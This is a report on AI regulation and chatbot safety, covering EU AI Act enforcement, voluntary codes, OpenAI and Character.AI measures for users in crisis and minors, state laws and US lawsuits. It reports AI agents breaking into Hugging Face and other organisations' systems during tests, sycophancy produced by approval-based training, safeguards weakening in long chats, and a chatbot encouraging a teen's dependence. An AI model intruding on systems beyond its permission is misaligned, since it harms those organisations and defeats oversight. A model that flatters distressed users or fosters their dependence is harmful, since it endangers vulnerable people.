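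Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signers of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the European Commission's list of signers.

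The European Commission promised AI developers who sign the EU code of practice that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Companies that refuse to sign the voluntary code may gain little freedom. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, interprets the office's first formal requests to mean that it expects a developer either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the office is using the code as its benchmark for every developer.

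### What has the EU enforced?

The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

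The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

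The most serious cases concern AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

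Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had by then held its new powers for four months. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

An investigation could fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who think this exemption covers the two incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes most sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory, and these did not. But the Act has no clear provision that removes the exemption when a test goes wrong. The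 Commission would have a stronger case if the agents had been running on a model that the developer already sold.

It is also unclear which incidents companies must report. OpenAI did not file a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without making clear how serious an incident must be. Until the Commission or a court sets the threshold, companies will have to decide for themselves, and they have an interest in a high one.

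Even when a company reports everything, most of the evidence about it comes from the company itself. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Thirty-six people can check some of those claims, but they could hardly repeat the tests for every advanced model.

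### High-risk rules and unfinished standards

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, whatever model they run on, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). Companies that supply or use these systems were due to face detailed rules in August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

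A lack of technical standards was a main reason for the delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but an engineer needs to know which tests to run and how to record them. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that supply this detail. They missed their original 2025 deadline and then adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Once the Commission has formally recognised a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law. A company can use another method, but then it has to prove that the method works.

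National regulators were behind schedule as well. Member states had until August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of one. The AI Office supervises model developers, but national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the scrutiny companies face may vary widely by country.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, it has required that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine and that deepfakes be labelled, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026, and it addresses the harm Grok's users caused far more directly than anything in the code of practice.

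The refund chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act mainly requires it to disclose that it is a machine, which doesn't make its answers correct. An assistant that calculates a child's dose, however, might count as a medical device, in which case the product rules could apply to it, but not before August 2028.

### Promises without an inspector

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris Call with six countries on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French AI safety group CeSIA says the agreement is weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company that never considers outside testing appropriate would not clearly violate it.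 The published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), describes protecting citizens and businesses as the signers' "collective responsibility", which makes it hard to hold any one of them to a particular task.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Google's absence matters because one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, as *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September. Google is still subject to firmer commitments than those in the Paris Call, because it has signed the EU code, which is backed by a regulator.

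Microsoft's draft code has a narrower purpose, to describe how the company's own models should behave. It requires them to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when the company published it in September 2026, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

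Microsoft can rewrite the code at any time, but the rules are specific enough for an outsider to test, unlike "collective responsibility". An evaluator could give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, repeat this a thousand times and count how often the model stops.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In court, voluntary standards matter mainly in negligence cases. The classic American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still found the owners of these two responsible. It reasoned that a radio was cheap and useful, and that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

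Courts treat common practice and published standards as evidence of reasonable care but not proof. In the overdose case, the family could point to OWASP's advice to check important output and argue that the pharmacy ignored a known and inexpensive precaution. The pharmacy could cite its ISO certificate and test records in its defense. But the test records might hurt its case if they showed that managers knew about wrong doses and launched the assistant anyway.

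Contracts can make a standard binding more directly. A hospital buying an AI assistant might require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to fix every weakness on OWASP's list. If the supplier failed to, the hospital could claim for breach of contract without proving negligence. A patient usually could not enforce the contract, because the patient did not sign it. Some insurers also run their own certification schemes.

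Legislatures can also write a standard into law. Texas gives companies a defence under its AI law if they discover a violation through their own internal review and substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Neither law requires a company to adopt NIST's framework, but California's publication requirement makes it harder to ignore such standards without the public noticing.

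If a company advertises that it follows a standard but does not, US consumer protection authorities can treat the claim as deceptive. This risk gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, which may help explain phrases like "where appropriate".

### Can a certified company still be unsafe?

A factory can be certified under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, for following a consistent process, even if its product is badly designed. Critics of AI management standards have a similar worry. An auditor checks that the pharmacy assessed its risks, ran its tests and recorded the results, but does not test the assistant's answers to a large set of medical questions. A customer who sees the certificate may wrongly assume that someone has tested the answers this way.

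Defenders can reply that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider how its system could affect people, so a company with a plainly unsafe product should fail. They can add that a test result goes out of date when the developer updates the model. A sound process would make the pharmacy test again and give it a way to learn about mistakes that testers hadn't anticipated.

The reply justifies requiring a process, but not treating a certificate as evidence of accurate answers. Measuring how much certification helps would require comparing harm rates at certified and uncertified companies, and incident records are too patchy for that. Until better data exist, a hospital choosing an assistant should ask for the certificate's scope and for recent test results on the finished product, including how many wrong doses it gave.

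## What did chatbot makers change for users in crisis and for children?

Two lawsuits by parents whose teenage sons died by suicide center on harm that builds up over months, which tests of single messages miss. Adam Raine had used ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer had used the companion app Character.AI. Since 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI have changed how their chatbots respond to distress and what children can do with them, and some states now require similar measures.

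### Flattery, long chats, intimacy and memory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user and agree with them. Developers can cause it by accident when they train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to write more like the high-scoring ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and someone who tells a chatbot that his family is plotting against him may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the score that had limited flattery.

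OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Users in a small trial liked the new model, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and the company followed the users' judgment. This is fairly good evidence that training a model on approval can produce flattery, although OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The claim that flattery has contributed to deaths rests mainly on chat logs quoted in lawsuits.

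Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its rules forbid. The admission is credible because it was against the company's interest, but OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rate for the second test, but it must have been harder or used a different measure, because a rate above 95% cannot rise by half.

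Companion apps are designed to encourage intimacy. Character.AI markets its product as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. People also get attached to general-purpose chatbots. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some paying users asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in 2025 because they missed its warmth, and that some began building their own versions when the company retired it the next year. It is harder to show that attachment makes people ill, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot and may already be at greater risk.

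Memory across chats could make a chatbot more flattering and its users more attached to it, since a chatbot that stores a user's suspicions can bring them up again the next day. There is little evidence for this. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A chatbot without memory of earlier chats can miss the context of a user's question. A user might mention suicide in one chat, then open another and ask something that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI therefore trained a model to write short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about people in distress.

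### The changes in order

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update | Widespread reports that ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas |
| September 2025 | OpenAI starts testing a router for sensitive chats and launches parental controls | The Raine lawsuit on 26 August; discussions with state attorneys general |
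| October 2025 | OpenAI reports on a GPT-5 update meant to handle distress better | The company's admission in August that its safeguards could fail |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Several lawsuits that accused it of endangering children |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the rollout of age prediction | A plan it had announced in September |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A fall in use, according to the company |
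| May 2026 | OpenAI introduces notes that carry over between chats, and alerts to a contact whom an adult user chooses | Plans it had described in August 2025 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | A year of separate measures for teenagers |

The timing suggests that public pressure and lawsuits influenced these changes. VentureBeat (2025) reported the complaints that led to the rollback. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the day Raine's parents sued, and the router and parental controls followed within about a month (Ars Technica, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that September that he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

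It is less clear whether OpenAI retired GPT-4o for safety reasons. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had improved, and did not mention safety. But the model was central to the stalking case and to several suicide lawsuits, so the company had other reasons to retire it.

### How routing works

ChatGPT's router is software that normally chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. If the router detects signs of acute distress in a message, it can send the message to a reasoning model even if the user picked another model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company's tests indicated that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

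The router can miss distress. Someone who writes only that they have stopped seeing their friends might not trigger it. It also routes each message separately, as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). A user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then asks an ordinary-looking question could therefore be back with the first model. The notes introduced in 2026 should help with this if they are accurate.

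The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also switched models when prompts were merely emotional or personalised, and that users found out only if they asked which model was active. A grieving widow might notice that the replies had become colder without knowing why.

OpenAI trains every ChatGPT model to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Adults can also name a trusted contact, who must accept the role beforehand. If automated monitoring then detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. A trained team reviews the case, ideally in less than an hour, and can send the contact a general warning without any chat content, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

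### Parental controls and age prediction

Parental controls also work only if a parent invites a teenager aged 13 or over and the teenager accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off memory, voice or image generation. If OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts will be false, but considers this better than not alerting parents. Parents cannot read the conversations. A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent gets a notice.

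Age prediction is meant to find teenagers who never linked an account or who lied about their age. A model uses signals such as the topics discussed, the hours of use, the age of the account and the user's stated age to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT applies teen protections, which reduce exposure to gore, sexual or violent role play, dangerous challenges and extreme dieting. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI promises to give users the safer version when it is unsure of their age.

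An adult whom the system misclassifies as a minor can correct the error by submitting a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, to an outside company called Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Teenagers misclassified as adults have no reason to correct the error.

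That second error appears to be common, at least on new accounts. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. The age predictor may rely heavily on account history, and these accounts had only a week of it.

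Character.AI chose to remove the risky feature for minors instead of trying to make it safer. Nolan (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s and introduce a new system to check ages. Until the ban began, the company estimated age partly from the kind of character a user chose and limited suspected minors to two hours a day. Minors could still create images and reread old chats after the ban, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

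A ban does not depend on a model recognising distress, but it makes the age check much more important, because a 15-year-old who passes as an adult on Character.AI gets the full product. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, while others doubted the age checks.

OpenAI opposes a general ban. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is a good argument for keeping a homework tool, but it does not justify giving teenagers a companion that acts like a friend, and companies can offer the first without the second.

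### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the company's first estimates of how often users show signs of severe distress, and results for an updated GPT-5. It covers three problems.

| Problem | Share of weekly users with possible signs | Drop in bad responses in real use | Drop according to clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
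|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even these small shares represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society converted them to about 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures cannot be added together. They also do not measure how many people became distressed because of ChatGPT, since any service with so many users will reach many who were already unwell.

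The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of warning signs and used automated systems to look for them in conversations. If those systems wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. They could also miss people who hint at their plans instead of stating them. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

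A "bad response" is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own rules for such conversations. OpenAI measured the drop in bad responses in real use by comparing the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71 to 77% of the time, so experts often differ about what ChatGPT should write to a person in crisis.

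The clinicians' results are less impressive than they first appear. OpenAI had already reported that the August GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Another 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39%. The two results can both be right because the clinicians judged deliberately difficult conversations, which also makes their result the better guide to difficult cases.

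OpenAI did not publish the share of real conversations that still go wrong. If ChatGPT had mishandled conversations with 10% of the 1.2 million users who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, a 65% drop would still leave 42,000 people a week with a bad response.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI combined most of its measures for minors in ChatGPT for Teens, also called Teen mode. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to alert parents about eating disorders as well as self-harm, and said ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

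The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts in total and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026). After Teen mode launched, it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But it named a hotline in only 23% of the responses where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was needed, down from 33% before the launch. The share of responses that recommended a specific kind of health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

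The institute also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. It left hotlines out of 77% of the relevant responses, so the first figure must also count other kinds of referral. In conversations about friendship, Teen mode did no better than the earlier version. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

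The most serious result was that no parent account received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour. The only four alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This may explain some of the failures, but Fowler reports others long after that period. The delay is also a problem because a parent may link the accounts just when they have become worried.

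A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that Teen mode caused the decline in referrals, because OpenAI might have changed the underlying model during the same weeks. The testers were not real teenagers in crisis. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on parental controls in 2025 and called them "a good starting point", so it did not start out as an opponent.

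These findings may not conflict with OpenAI's reports of steady improvement, because the two measure different things. OpenAI checks replies against its own rules, under which advice to talk to a trusted adult might count as a good answer even without a hotline number. The press reports about the October findings all describe the institute's test, so they aren't independent confirmation. The institute tested only ChatGPT, so its results don't show whether Gemini, Claude or Character.AI would do better on the same prompts.

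OpenAI could settle part of the dispute with its own records. When Teen mode launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute pointed out that outsiders did not know how well age prediction worked, how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived or how often the system failed to send one.

### California's SB 243 and other state laws

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably would not cover the pharmacy's assistant.

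The company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the details. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

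Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Other states leave enforcement to officials.

| State law | Applies to | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Disclosure, crisis protocol, extra protection for known minors | Injured people, through lawsuits |
| New York's AI companion law (November 2025) | Companion chatbots | Crisis protocol; reminders at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
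| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Mental health chatbots | Disclosure; limits on selling users' data and on advertising | State consumer protection officials |
| Illinois, HB 1806 (August 2025) | AI used for therapy | Bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or providing therapy by itself | State licensing department |

SB 243's protection for minors is weaker because it applies only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor. If age prediction fails to identify a 13-year-old, the company can argue that it did not know. A court might reject that argument if the child had stated her age in the chat, as the institute's testers did. The crisis rule is also limited because it requires a protocol but sets no minimum success rate. A family could cite missed referrals as evidence that the company did not follow its protocol, but a company that usually followed a sensible one would have a defence.

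California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

State attorneys general have asked for more than either law requires. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI to demand independent audits, with findings that auditors could publish without company interference. *Be Prepared for an AI Crackdown from U.S. State Attorneys General* (Johnston, 2025) compares these audits to financial audits. Johnston's employer, Alice, sells AI safety tools and so benefits from talk of a crackdown, but attorneys general can already sue over deceptive practices and dangers to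 children.

Such audits would combine a focus on child safety with access to company records. The Youth AI Safety Institute could publish a damning verdict, but it could not look inside OpenAI to see why the alerts failed. Evaluators whom developers invite in get much better access, but they mostly study hacking, weapons and loss of control. An auditor with access to alert records could determine how many serious conversations reached a reviewer, how long each took to get there and how many parents received no alert. The letter cannot compel any company to allow such audits.

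### What adults lose

Measures for children also affect adults, because a company has to examine everyone's behaviour to find the minors. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager must show their face or an identity document to regain full access. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticised OpenAI for describing the selfie check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics. Age prediction spares most adults an identity check. Requiring a check from every user would probably find more minors but would collect far more sensitive data.

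Alerts carry a different privacy risk, because a teenager who expects a parent to find out may stop confiding in ChatGPT. An alert could also endanger a teenager whose parents are violent. OpenAI has people review cases first and shares limited information, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. An adult who chooses a trusted contact has much more control.

Adults have also complained of over-blocking, often with the phrase "Treat us like adults". OpenAI partly accepted the criticism in January 2026, when it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". In April 2025 it had erred by giving users' approval too much weight, but these complaints deserve some weight because a person who feels lectured may leave without reading the hotline number.

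Some people lost a source of support when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. About 0.1% of users still used it each day, which would be around 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. Some had grown dependent on a model known for flattery, which is a reason both to replace it and to do so gradually. OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice. Software developers could still use GPT-4o at first, but a chatbot that someone built with it might lack ChatGPT's break reminders, routing and alerts.

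## Can US victims sue the maker of a chatbot?

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine led to lawsuits and product changes. A family that sues a chatbot maker faces up to five legal questions: whether the chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, whether a federal law shields the company, whether the company owed the victim a duty of care, and whether the chatbot caused the harm. By early December 2026, judges had let some of these suits go forward, but no US court appears to have held a chatbot maker liable for a death.

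Most rulings so far have been on motions to dismiss, which defendants file before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes everything the family alleges is true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. A family that survives the motion can demand documents and question witnesses, but it has not proved anything yet.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to Character.AI characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the characters drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that he killed himself in February 2024 moments after one of them urged him to "come home". In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Her suit was the first wrongful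 death case in the US against an AI company, according to a petition by her lawyers attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims continue.

| Question | Defence argument | Ruling of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | The app is a service that delivers ideas and expression | It is a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed |
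| Is the output protected speech? | The First Amendment protects the output and users' right to receive it | The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, but the company could assert its users' rights |
| Does Section 230 apply? | The defendants did not rely on it in their motions | Not decided |
| Was there a duty of care? | The company owed Setzer no such duty | On the facts alleged, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk, which was enough |
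| Did the app cause the death? | A matter for later evidence | Not decided |

The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let Garcia's case against Google proceed too, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped its makers.

Judge Conway found that the defendants had not yet explained why text assembled by a language model is speech, so they could try again with better arguments. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* overstates this result.

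In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google announced settlements with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and a settlement is not an admission of fault. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review the ruling in Garcia's case, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Is a chatbot a product?

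If a chatbot is a product, the family can sue under product liability law, which lecture slides from George Mason University (2026) describe as well developed and, to some, "highly punitive". But courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. By that reasoning, the pharmacy's assistant looks more like a chart because it gives a father a number to act on, while a chatbot that discusses Stoic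 philosophy with a teenager looks more like a book.

Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas partly avoids this problem. Garcia could complain that the app did not check ages or let users exclude indecent content, regardless of what a character had written. The distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is a design feature, because training produces it, but it can harm people only through what the chatbot writes.

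A family must then show that the design was defective. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, discusses why this is hard with a language model. An engineer can point to the weak rung on a ladder, but a model has billions of parameters and may answer the same question differently each time. The Raine family argues that OpenAI already had a safer design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

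The changes OpenAI made after Raine's death, such as routing and parental alerts, would help that argument if a jury could hear about them. Courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. The California Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. Whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore determine whether the jury hears about the changes, as well as what the family has to prove.

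Early rulings settle little. In a tentative ruling posted on Rulings.law (2023), a California judge held that plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue with their claim that the Uber app was a product, but would need evidence later. The ruling also quotes the state's rule that a trial court's written decisions set no precedent.

### Is the output protected speech?

Courts have long rejected suits that blame a song or a film for a suicide, and Character.AI relied on such cases. It argued that a company makes expressive choices when it builds a system for producing text, and that users have a right to receive that text even if no human wrote it. Judge Conway let the company rely on the second argument, which is the stronger one because the First Amendment protects readers and listeners.

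Garcia replied that a song's author means something by it, while a model generates likely words. This argument can be too broad, because few judges would let a state ban chatbots from criticising its governor simply because a model has no opinions. A narrower reply is that protected speech can still lead to liability in some circumstances, whether a person or a model composed it.

Cases about people who encouraged suicides partly support that reply. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court held in 2019 that the First Amendment did not protect her words. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists of words. If a court followed the Minnesota approach,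 a family would have a better case if it could show that the chatbot gave specific instructions rather than only agreeing with the user's gloomy statements.

California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Plaintiffs in four of the first eight ChatGPT cases in the San Francisco litigation cite laws of this kind to support their negligence claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Breaking a safety statute can count as evidence of negligence, which would help the families. But the crime requires a deliberate act, and it is not obvious who acted deliberately when a model wrote the message and no employee read it.

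Recent rulings on social media help families suing chatbot makers less than they may seem to. A federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what a child will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. But those algorithms choose which posts to show, while a chatbot composes sentences, which look much more like speech.

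### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a visitor to a health forum posts a dose ten times too high, an injured reader generally cannot sue the forum over the post. The immunity does not cover content that the service created or developed "in whole or in part".

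In Raine's case, OpenAI has cited Section 230 among its defences. A company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a prompt the user wrote. That argument is weaker if the pharmacy assistant's wrong dose appears in neither the training data nor the father's question, because then the company's own model composed it. Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, and the two legislators who wrote the law have expressed the same view, but these opinions do not bind courts.

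Character.AI would have had a somewhat better claim to immunity because its users write the descriptions of many characters, though the model still writes the replies.

Some defenders of immunity argue that liability would discourage safety work. Courts ask whether a service helped develop the harmful content, so a company that trains its model carefully and rewrites its answers looks more like an author than one that does nothing. The company could protect itself by shaping the output less. A similar problem arose in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year to remove that penalty for moderating.

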